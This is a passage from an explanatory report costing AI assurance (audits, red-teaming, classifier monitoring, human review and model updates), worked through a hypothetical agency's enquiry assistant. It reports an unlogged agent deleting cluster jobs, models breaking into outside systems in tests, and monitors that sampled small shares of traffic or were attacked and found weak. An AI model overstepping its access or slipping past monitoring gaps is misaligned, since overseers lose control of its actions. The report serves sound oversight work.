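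However, METR disclosed in the companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted from public view a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

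Deeper access also requires more of a scarce workforce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Six specialists at an assumed $2,000 a day each for 220 days would cost $2.64 million a year, close to the estimate for the higher audit levels. METR's actual costs may be quite different.

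Spending more on audits would not settle every question. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also notes that companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Part of today's audit spending therefore goes toward research into how to audit.

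### Delay

Assurance can also delay development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, so it counts as a prevention cost in the quality-cost scheme. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

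Such a delay costs the company income and competitive advantage, plus whatever it spends on staff and processors it can't use for something else. Multiplying Anthropic's weekly spending by six would overstate the cost of idle staff and processors, because smaller-scale research continues. The lost income and advantage are harder to estimate because they depend on what competitors do in the meantime. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind costs too much. If so, the cost of delay may influence decisions more than any auditor's fee. Companies do sometimes accept delays, however. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training for safety before Amodei's announcement.

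If the agency launches late, it loses the money the assistant would have saved in the meantime. If that were $100,000 a month, waiting six weeks for repairs would cost about $138,000, more than twice the red-team budget below. This loss is not a cash expense, and the lifecycle formula has no term for it. The agency should consider it when deciding when to launch, but adding it to cash spending would mix two kinds of cost.

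### Who pays the auditor?

Businesses usually pay for their own audits. This gives auditors a reason to please their clients, and Brundage and colleagues warn of the "rubber stamping" that occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Refusing fees only partly solves the problem, because an evaluator funded by donations still needs the developer's permission to examine the next model and may soften its criticism to keep that access.

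Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) shows the conflict at a large scale. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist. Accenture was already a customer of Anthropic and is the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that the fee may not make it dependent, but the arrangement still falls short of what Anthropic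 recommends.

Public money is the obvious alternative, but there is little of it. The UK institute's £66 million a year, which also supports much besides audits, is less than half of the $200 million a year that Anthropic's pledge alone averages. Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers, large customers, or an industry levy pay for audits. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate estimates of risk, and even a small levy might support many more auditors. Evidence on how well these arrangements work is limited, and Brundage and colleagues recommend none of them for now, although their description of AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

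Requiring independence also reduces the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and planned to join METR soon afterwards. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so a rule that kept people like Benton out of audits for a year would protect independence but probably raise fees.

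### The enquiry assistant's red-team line

The agency hires outside experts for 20 days a year at $2,000 a day and sets aside $20,000 for repairs. As before, the figures are invented.

| Item | Yearly cost (invented) |
|---|---|
| Preparation and access, 3 expert-days | $6,000 |
| Testing, 10 expert-days | $20,000 |
| Analysis and report, 4 expert-days | $8,000 |
| Retesting after repairs, 3 expert-days | $6,000 |
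| Repairs by the agency's staff or supplier | $20,000 |
| Total | $60,000 |

This is half a cent per conversation, or 10% of the yearly serving cost. It excludes the cost of rerunning the 500 scenarios after a repair, which is already included in the testing line.

Twenty days is far less than the 3,000 hours, or 375 working days, that Anthropic's volunteers spent on a single set of safeguards, so the agency's experts will have to focus on the most harmful failures, such as wrong deadlines or the disclosure of personal details. Specialists at $500 an hour would raise the total to $100,000. The repair figure is even less certain. It pays for 200 hours at $100 an hour, which would be enough to correct guidance and instructions but probably not for a redesign.

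This budget line does not include a frontier audit. The lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit, $300,000, is five times the red-team budget. The vendor is better placed to pay for one because it can spread the cost over all of its model's conversations. If the model handled 10 billion conversations a year, a $600,000 audit would add 0.006 cents to the cost of each.

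## What does it cost to monitor a system in use?

Tests, red-team exercises and audits describe a system at particular moments. Monitoring has to go on for as long as people use the system, and most of its cost grows with the number of conversations. For one month, the cost is:

*V* × *a* + *V* × *f* × *m* × *w* + *s* × *m* × *w*

*V* is the number of conversations, and *a* is the price of one automatic check. *f* is the flag rate, the share of conversations that the check sends to a person. *m* is the number of minutes a review takes, and *w* is the reviewer's cost per minute. The last term is the cost of having people read *s* randomly chosen conversations to find harm that the automatic check misses.

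### From log to repair

Monitoring starts with a log of each conversation, which has to include the text, the time, the model version and the guidance the enquiry assistant used. If a conversation takes up 20 kilobytes, a year's logs fill 240 gigabytes. Storing them costs $6 a month, at an assumed 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month.

Gaps in the log can cost far more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an agent that nobody was logging or monitoring deleted many jobs from a sensitive computing cluster. Staff learned about the agent only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check.

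The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so Anthropic had to scan its saved transcripts with a model. At the model judge's 1.4 cents a call, scanning all 133 million would cost about $1.9 million.

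The next step is an automatic check, which can run before or after the system acts. A check that runs beforehand can prevent harm, but it may delay answers and will sometimes block good ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the company built for its security tests after its models broke into outside systems. It blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. A check that runs afterwards can wait for cheap computing time overnight, but by then someone may have acted on wrong advice.

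When the check scores a conversation above a chosen threshold, a reviewer decides whether the problem is real. The reviewer escalates real problems to someone with the authority to act, such as the service's manager, a lawyer or the vendor. That person arranges the repair and decides whether to contact the people affected.

Monitoring can flag faults faster than staff can repair them. This happened at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when automatic reviews of its training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error, flagged faults faster than staff could fix or filter them out. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair.

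### The price of an automatic check

An automatic check can be a full-size model used as a judge, a smaller model trained for the purpose (a classifier), or a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the internal signals a model already produces while answering. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared all three as ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The table gives the computing cost of each as a share of the cost of running the guarded model, and the amount that share would come to for the enquiry assistant, which costs $600,000 a year to serve.

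| Check | Extra computing | Yearly cost for the enquiry assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size model as judge | 100% | $600,000 |
| Large classifier | 25% | $150,000 |
| Medium classifier | 9% | $54,000 |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | $25,500 |
| Small classifier | 2% | $12,000 |
| Smallest classifier | 0.6% | $3,600 |
| Probe | 0.1% | $600 |

The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret. On the researchers' test data, the best probes detected harmful requests at least as well as the small classifier, which costs about 20 times as much. The retrained layer did about as well as the large classifier.

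Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block requests for help with weapons, show how quickly these costs can fall. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing cost of the model it protected. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost of the newer version at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists a "relative compute overhead" of 3.5% for the new system, but this is a share of the old filters' compute, not the model's. Taking 3.5% of the old filters' 23.7% overhead gives 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's "roughly 1%". The match can only be approximate because the two systems guarded different models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a larger model's compute.

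Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages, as Anthropic also did when it searched 481 million transcripts:

Cost = cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check

In an intermediate version, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and sent about 10% of traffic to it. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second check on all traffic. The final version uses a probe as the first check, at almost no cost, and sends 5.5% of traffic to the second. Its total is about 0.055 times that same cost, which matches the eightfold reduction from the intermediate version that the paper reports.

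Filters also block some harmless requests, a burden that falls mostly on the public. The 2025 filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the new ones refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic. On 12 million conversations a year, those rates would mean 45,600 and 6,000 refusals. The new design accounts for only part of the improvement, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests in production traffic.

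The agency pays $30,000 a year to monitor the enquiry assistant with a classifier, at a quarter of a cent per conversation. This is 5% of the serving cost, between the small and medium classifiers in the table. The agency can't expect to monitor the assistant for 1%. Probes need access to the model's internal signals, and a customer who rents a model usually sees only its text, so the vendor would have to run the probe. Wrong advice is also harder to detect than a request about weapons, because the check has to compare each answer with the current guidance. The model judge in the agency's tests does this for 1.4 cents a turn, but running it on all five turns of every conversation would cost $840,000 a year, more than serving.

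### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 100 of the enquiry assistant's million conversations in a month are harmful, and the classifier flags 5,000 conversations, including 80 of the harmful ones. Then 1.6% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

This can happen even with an accurate classifier. The other 4,920 flags come from 999,900 harmless conversations, so the classifier wrongly flags only about 0.5% of those. But there are almost 10,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and 0.5% of such a large group is far more than 80. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. In general:

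Share of flags that are right = *h* × *r* / (*h* × *r* + (1 − *h*) × *e*)

Here *h* is the share of conversations that are harmful (0.0001), *r* is the share of those the classifier catches (0.8), and *e* is the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags (0.00492). If the assistant improved and only 50 conversations in a million were harmful, *h* would halve and the share of flags that are correct would fall to 0.8%, so each remaining harmful conversation would cost more to find.

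Reviewing a flagged conversation takes 3.6 minutes, which costs $3 at $50 an hour. Reviewing 5,000 of them a month costs $15,000, or $187.50 for each harmful case found. The agency could save money by raising the threshold so that the classifier flags fewer conversations, but it would miss more harm. The figures below are invented but follow the usual pattern, in which each additional harmful case costs more to find.

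| Flags a month | Harmful cases found | Harmful cases missed | Share of flags that are right | Review cost a month | Cost of each additional case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 5% | $3,000 | $60 |
| 5,000 | 80 | 20 | 1.6% | $15,000 | $400 |
| 20,000 | 95 | 5 | 0.5% | $60,000 | $3,000 |

The last column is the one to use for choosing a threshold. Going from 1,000 flags to 5,000 finds 30 more cases for $12,000, or $400 each, although the average cost per case at 5,000 flags is only $187.50. If finding a case prevents about $1,000 of harm, 5,000 flags are worth paying for but 20,000 are not. The answer would be different for a system whose failures could injure someone.

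A second automatic check could reduce the bill without changing the threshold. Suppose the model judge screens the 5,000 flagged conversations at seven cents each and removes 80% of the false alarms, but also discards four real cases. Reviewers would then read 1,060 conversations. The judge and the reviewers together would cost $3,530 a month instead of $15,000, or about $46 per case found. But the agency cannot tell whether the judge would discard four real cases or 40 until it has a large set of flags that people have reviewed, so its budget assumes that people read every flag.

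Anthropic already uses a second stage for its internal monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, a follow-up process removes false positives and leaves about 50 agent transcripts a week for specialists to read. Agent transcripts can be very long, and if each took an hour to read, 50 a week would require more than one full-time specialist.

### Finding what the monitor misses

The agency doesn't know that 100 conversations a month are harmful. Its staff see 5,000 flags and confirm some of them. The remaining 20 harmful conversations are among the 995,000 that the classifier passed. If reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 of these a month, they will find a missed case about once every four years. After a full year of clean samples (12,000 conversations), the agency can conclude only that the classifier misses fewer than about 250 cases a month, by the rule of three.

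The sample is better at finding common faults that nobody designed the classifier to catch. If 1% of answers quote last year's fee, about ten will turn up in the first month's sample. The sample is probably good value at $3,000 a month.

Cheaper methods can give a rough idea of how much the classifier misses. Staff can feed it 100 conversations known to be harmful and count how many it flags. This takes almost no computing but tests only the kinds of harm that staff have thought of. They can also compare the flags with complaints. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 cases from flags, the public reports ten, and eight of those ten are among the 80. The classifier apparently catches about 80% of harmful conversations, so the total is about 80 / 0.8 = 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method assumes that complaints and flags are independent. If people mostly complain about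 obvious cases that the classifier also catches easily, the estimated total will be too low.

The agency could also have experts attack its monitor. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. Fifteen working days of such testing would cost $30,000 at the $2,000 a day assumed for the agency's red team, as much as the agency's classifier costs in a year.

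Operators can also miss harm because they check only part of the traffic. Checking 0.2% of it costs one five-hundredth as much as checking everything. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic's coverage varied widely by type of internal traffic. One monitor checked the output of all extended-reasoning work in common agent set-ups and 5% of similar work elsewhere. Another, which also checked the prompts, covered 25% of high-impact actions by coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest.

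At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a problem would have to occur about 350 times before the monitor had an even chance of reading one example. According to the blog, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic monitored at this rate. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

### Late answers, logs and privacy

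Reviewers can often check an answer against the agency's guidance within minutes. People discover other errors only months later, when a payment fails or an office rejects an application, and hospitals may wait even longer to learn whether a prediction about a patient was right. Because of these delays, and because some people never find out that the assistant misled them, the cases confirmed in a given month understate the harm done that month.

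Late discoveries are also a reason to keep logs longer. The security incident that Anthropic overlooked until August 2026 happened in January. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found this incident by searching them.

Keeping data for a long time conflicts with privacy, since the public's questions may contain names, debts and medical details. Some of Anthropic's business customers have agreements that the company will keep none of their data. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The blogger expects that customers in heavily regulated fields may leave as a result.

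Storing the logs costs the agency very little, so the main expense is protecting them. Someone has to remove personal details, control who can read the conversations, delete them on time and answer people who ask what the agency holds about them. One compromise is to delete most conversations after 30 days and keep those that reviewers have read, about 6,000 a month, for longer. The agency could then study its known failures, but it would usually have no record of a conversation that someone complained about three months later.

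### Tired reviewers

Reading 100 flagged conversations takes a reviewer six hours, and on average only 1.6 of them contain a real problem. After several days of this, a reviewer may well start dismissing flags out of habit. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags on its training environments as false positives, which left faulty environments in use too long. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

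If the agency's reviewers missed a quarter of the real cases they were shown, they would confirm 60 instead of 80, and the cost per confirmed case would rise from $187.50 to $250. A second reading of every tenth flag would cost $1,500 a month and help reveal these misses. The agency could also plant known failures among the flags to see whether reviewers notice them.

Companies that run driverless vehicles have more experience of managing fatigue, because they need people on duty day and night. In a letter to the US senator Edward Markey, the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) describes 12-hour shifts for the remote staff who advise its trucks. These staff alternate between three and four shifts a week, must leave their desks during breaks, and receive training in managing fatigue. May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, wrote in a reply published with Aurora's that its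 remote staff must complete a questionnaire before each shift, which includes a question about whether they are well rested.

Staff on Aurora's shift pattern work an average of 42 hours a week, so keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes four people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

### Staffing for driverless taxis

Waymo operates driverless taxis in the United States. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles in the fleet. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. At an assumed $30 an hour, remote assistance would cost about 88 cents a ride. If Waymo used Aurora's shift pattern, it would need at least 280 people to keep 70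 on duty.

Waymo's assistants respond when a car requests information rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can reject their advice. The number of staff therefore depends on how often cars make requests and how quickly they need a reply, but there are no public figures on how often they make them. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often people step in. The 1.8 minutes may include a lot of waiting, so the figure doesn't show how much help a typical ride needs.

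The number of staff needed per vehicle can fall quickly. 虎嗅网's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the driverless-taxi company Pony.ai went from one remote safety operator for every 20 cars to one for every 30. This cuts the staff needed per car by a third, and the article lists it among the main reasons the company's cars now cover their operating costs in Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

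Human oversight also introduces errors. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

The enquiry assistant's reviewers can wait until the next working day to read flagged conversations, so the agency does not need a reviewer on duty at all times. Round-the-clock cover would cost $438,000 a year at $50 an hour, more than twice the cost of reading the conversations during office hours. The 300 hours of flagged conversations each month would fill only about 40% of the hours on duty.

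### The enquiry assistant's monitoring line

As in the earlier sections, the figures are invented.

| Item | Yearly cost (invented) |
|---|---|
| Classifier, 12 million conversations at $0.0025 | $30,000 |
| Review of 60,000 flagged conversations at $3 | $180,000 |
| Review of 12,000 random conversations at $3 | $36,000 |
| Total | $246,000 |

This monitoring costs about two cents per conversation, or 41% of the yearly serving cost. People account for 88% of the monitoring cost, so even a free classifier would save only 12%.

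A classifier that produced half as many flags and still caught the same 80 cases would save $90,000 a year, three times what the classifier costs now. Review time matters just as much. If each review took ten minutes instead of 3.6, the reviews alone would cost $600,000 a year, as much as serving.

The reviews take 4,320 hours a year, the work of 2.4 full-time staff at 1,800 hours each. If the agency can't hire part-time reviewers or share them with another service, it will need three full-time reviewers, and their pay will be $270,000 instead of $216,000. The spare hours would allow for second readings and for months with more flags than usual. The budget does not include the cost of correcting the guidance or helping the people affected after a reviewer confirms a problem.

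## What does it cost to keep a system up to date?

When reviewers confirm that the enquiry assistant is giving wrong answers, the agency has to pay to change and requalify it. Errors build up if the agency updates the assistant too seldom, but updating too often wastes money on changes and tests. The yearly cost therefore depends on the timing of updates as well as the price of each one.

### What makes an update necessary

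*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulates three patterns of drift. In abrupt drift, the right answers change suddenly, as when a new fee takes effect. In gradual drift, they change slowly, for instance as applicants' circumstances move away from those in the test scenarios. In recurring drift, an old pattern comes back, as tax questions do every year.

Changes in data don't always make a system worse. Dasari compared the earlier and later halves of 590,000 transactions from a public fraud-detection dataset. Of the 428 features, 190 had shifted, but this did not consistently reduce accuracy. An organisation that updated its system after every such shift would pay for some updates it did not need.

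New rules can also make a system out of date. Hanif (2025), in *The Shadow Costs of AI and How to Bring Them to Light*, imagines a law against turning right on a red light, which would suddenly make part of a driverless car's training wrong. The agency can handle most new rules by editing the guidance the assistant answers from, provided someone finds every page that gives the old rule, such as an old fee. The agency has less control over its vendor, which can change the model or withdraw it.

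### When a vendor withdraws a model

An organisation can often keep using an old version of ordinary software for years, but a model hosted by a vendor stops working when the vendor shuts it down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Kim also cites trackers that put a model's life at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

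Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off withdrawn models, and matched 5,139 of them to announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the moves away from models already shut down came after the shutdown date. Two people who read a sample of these late changes classed 40% as repairs to live systems, 45% as planned work that mentioned no fault, and the rest as cleanup.

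Public code includes many hobby projects, so an agency with a support contract would probably be late less often. But popular projects were late as often as obscure ones, and projects that had been through one withdrawal were late just as often the next time. Longer notice seemed to help. Only 13% of moves were late when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, compared with 89% for Anthropic models withdrawn on 60 to 114 days' notice. However, moving off the OpenAI service required rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

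Some applications failed without any visible error. One that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time after its model disappeared. A check that only tested whether the service was running would have missed this.

The amount of code that developers had to change varied with the type of application. The table gives Kim's medians.

| Application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
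| Sends instructions to a model | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tool user | 5 | 63 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model with extra training on the developer's examples | 14 | 693 |

The enquiry assistant answers from documents, so 155 lines is the closest comparison. Writing them might take a few days. Testing whether the assistant still works would probably take longer, and many developers seem to skip this. Only 4.5% of the messages accompanying the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, although some developers may have tested without saying so.

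### What requalification involves

An update can introduce new failures even when it raises the average score. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a replacement model raised the score on 100 questions from 75 to 79. It correctly answered seven questions that the old model had missed, but missed three that the old model had answered correctly. If one of those three concerned a payment deadline, the agency would need to know before release.

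Random variation between runs makes such comparisons harder. Liu and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which a median of 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail when testers reran the same set-up, as many as when they changed the scaffold. The agency should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one, which would cost another $600 in computing for its 500 scenarios.

Repairs need testing too. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, developers adjusted agents' scaffolds without changing the models. Accuracy on 236 test tasks fell from 65.8% to 56.1% when they adopted the best-scoring adjustment each time without further checks, but was 66.5% when they weighed each adjustment's gains against its new failures.

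*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a full model replacement at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and withdrawals force it to replace a model about every 12 months. One product answers questions in 5.3 million chats a month. When its model, Claude 3 Haiku, neared withdrawal, the team compared 11 candidates that had already passed checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost.

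Two candidates could not reliably produce the required format. The team tested the others with 451 questions, only 51 of them from its own test set. Three people graded 146 answers to measure how often the automatic judges were wrong. On Verint's own questions, even the best judge passed an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers. The team corrected the scores for these errors and dropped 200 questions that produced too few wrong answers to check the judges.

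One candidate replacement answered about nine percentage points fewer of Verint's questions correctly than the old model. The model Verint chose as its main replacement answered about ten points more correctly than the old one and was cheaper to run, so a forced update can offset some of its own cost.

Preparation makes later replacements quicker. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months the first time it adapted its prompts, the written instructions that guide a model, to a new model. The company then adopted a fixed procedure in which staff run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail until all the tests pass, and then check the current workload for regressions. This reduced the time to a couple of weeks. These are calendar times, so the labour cost depends on how many people were involved.

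### Technical debt

Updates cost more when earlier shortcuts have made a system hard to change. In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared such shortcuts to debt, because the time they save has to be paid back later with interest. *Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), a paper from Google, warned that systems that learn from data can easily incur "massive ongoing maintenance costs". *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explained in more detail why these systems are easy to launch but expensive to maintain.

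Their first reason is that a model's inputs are entangled: the model weighs them together, so changing one can alter the effect of all the others. Engineers therefore can't improve one part in isolation. Systems can also influence each other through their users. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving the first changes which reviews people click on.

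Other teams may start using a model's output without telling its owners. If another department copied the enquiry assistant's answers into its leaflets, for example, a change to the assistant could make its advice differ from theirs. Finally, Sculley and colleagues describe "glue code", which connects a general-purpose package to the rest of a system. They suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue, which makes it expensive to try another package.

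The argument draws on experience at Google, and the 5% is an illustration, not an average. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) measures part of the problem with 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. A team with totals of 5, 4, 6 and 1 therefore scores 1, which suggests possible serious gaps in reliability.

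Breck and colleagues used the list in structured interviews with 36 Google teams. No test was used by more than 80% of the teams. One of the least used checks that the system calculates its inputs the same way in training and in live use, although differences between the two had caused faults for many teams. Several teams had assumed that a larger system upstream or downstream would catch their errors. All the teams were at one company with unusually strong engineering, so the interviews can't be used to estimate rates for organisations in general.

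These Google papers mostly concerned models that a company trained on its own data. Applications built on a bought model need less of that machinery but depend on prompts and a vendor. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, examined 93,142 files of code collected in January 2024 and found 6,042 comments in which programmers seemed to admit a shortcut, often with the word "TODO". In a sample of 998 of these comments, prompts were the largest source of debt specific to language models, at 6.6%. All such sources made up only 18%.

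Applications built on language models don't seem to contain more admitted technical debt than older machine-learning software. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 projects of each kind, along with 159 that used no machine learning. Programmers admitted debt in 3.95% of comments in the language-model projects and 4.10% in the older machine-learning ones. The true shares are probably lower, because 44% of the flagged language-model comments checked by hand were false alarms. Programmers removed about half of all admitted debt in the language-model projects, but only 4.2% of the first shortcuts in each file.

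Counting admissions also misses debt that nobody has noticed. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) gives examples such as an instruction whose purpose no one remembers and a standard for good answers that only a former employee knew. If an agency has no test for an answer, it won't see that a new model has made the answer worse, so no programmer will write a "TODO" about it.

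The studies use many different measures of upkeep, but none of those in the table is an amount of money.

| Study | Sample and method | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Breck and colleagues | Interviews with 36 Google teams | Tests in use |
| Aljohani and Do | Comments in 93,142 code files | Admitted shortcuts |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues | History of 477 software projects | Admitted shortcuts and how long they last |
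| Kim | 5,139 code changes matched to withdrawals | Days, files and lines of code |
| Casey and colleagues | Replacement of one model at Verint | Accuracy, style, response time and relative price |
| *Prompt Migration* | Experience at Tursio | Weeks |

An agency that wants a budget in dollars therefore has to record its own hours for each update.

### How often to update

Suppose an update costs *R* and makes the system fully current. Losses from staleness, meaning the harm done by out-of-date answers, then start at zero and grow by *a* per month each month. After *t* months they are running at *a* × *t* a month. Over *T* months they add up to *aT*²/2, the area of a triangle with base *T* and height *aT*. Adding the cost of one update and dividing by *T* gives:

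Average monthly cost = *R*/*T* + *aT*/2

Waiting longer reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*R*/*T*² + *a*/2, is zero:

*T* = √(2*R*/*a*)

For the enquiry assistant, we use invented figures of $40,000 for *R* and $5,000 for *a*. The $40,000 covers $15,000 for changing the prompts, guidance and software, and $25,000 for requalification. If each harmful conversation does $1,000 of harm, the $5,000 means that each month has five more harmful conversations than the month before. The best interval between updates is √16, or four months. Updates and staleness then each cost $10,000 a month, for a total of $20,000.

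Now suppose the agency leaves requalification out of the calculation because another department pays for it.

| | Full cost counted | Requalification left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an update in the calculation | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Interval chosen | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| Monthly cost the agency expects | $20,000 | about $12,250 |
| True monthly cost | $20,000 | about $22,500 |

The agency updates too often and pays nearly twice what it expects. Updating at the best interval would save it about $29,000 a year. The calculation assumes that someone still requalifies the system for each update. If nobody does, the agency saves $25,000 per update but may release new faults each time.

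The interval doesn't have to be exact. Updating every two months or every eight would cost $25,000 a month, only 25% more than the minimum. Even if staleness losses grew four times as fast as the agency thought, its four-month interval would cost 25% more than the best one. This helps because *a* is much harder to measure than *R*. Breck and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of age by giving a small share of users an older model and comparing the results.

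Very long intervals between updates also carry a risk that the formula leaves out. Breck and colleagues warn that if one engineer updates a model by hand once or twice a year and then leaves, others may struggle to repeat the process, even with careful written instructions.

### When losses do not rise steadily

Most research on the timing of updates concerns models that organisations retrain themselves. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) credits Žliobaitė and colleagues (2015) with the idea that an update must justify its cost. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) added that the harm from an outdated model depends on what users ask, and is small if the model's mistakes are in areas that hardly anyone asks about.

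*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) includes computing, energy, data collection, expert labour and the risk of a new release in the cost of retraining. It divides this cost by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong to get a ratio, α. Its method forecasts how accurate the old and new models will be, and recommends retraining when the likely gain outweighs α. On six of seven datasets, the method had a lower combined cost of retraining and errors than three other cost-aware methods and several drift detectors.

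In one test on electricity prices, the best plan with perfect knowledge of the future retrained 5.6 times on average when α was 0.1, and never when α was 0.9. The drift detectors retrained equally often in both cases because they did not factor in cost.

The square-root formula is a poor guide to abrupt drift. If a new rule causes $15,000 of harm a month from its first day and the next update is three months away, waiting costs $45,000, more than an extra update. Correcting the relevant guidance and testing only the affected answers would probably cost even less than an extra update. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* also considers alerting a person or returning to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version can suit recurring drift, but a buyer can't go back to a model that the vendor has withdrawn.

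When losses rise at an uneven rate, the agency should update once the current monthly loss reaches the average monthly cost since the last update, including the price of one update. In the steady case, this rule also gives four months, when both figures are $20,000.

Simple triggers that update a system only when errors rise can perform badly. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations in which each policy had a limited number of retrainings and new models took time to enter service. Where models stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule beat both triggers after abrupt and gradual drift. On artificial data, the schedule's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points higher for abrupt drift and 9.8 to 16 points higher for gradual drift. One trigger reacted to random variation and used up its retrainings before the real change came, while the other often missed gradual drift. The triggers did better only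 when drift was recurring.

Dasari used simple models and assumed that the correct answers arrived immediately, whereas the agency may learn of some errors months later. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested delayed feedback and found that a cautious policy that learned when to retrain outperformed a fixed schedule with the same number of updates. A schedule is therefore a reasonable starting point, but an organisation with many models might save money with a more sophisticated method.

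None of these methods works well if nobody can estimate the cost of errors. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own approach. Estimating that cost is difficult for a public service because much of the harm falls on the public.

### The enquiry assistant's update line

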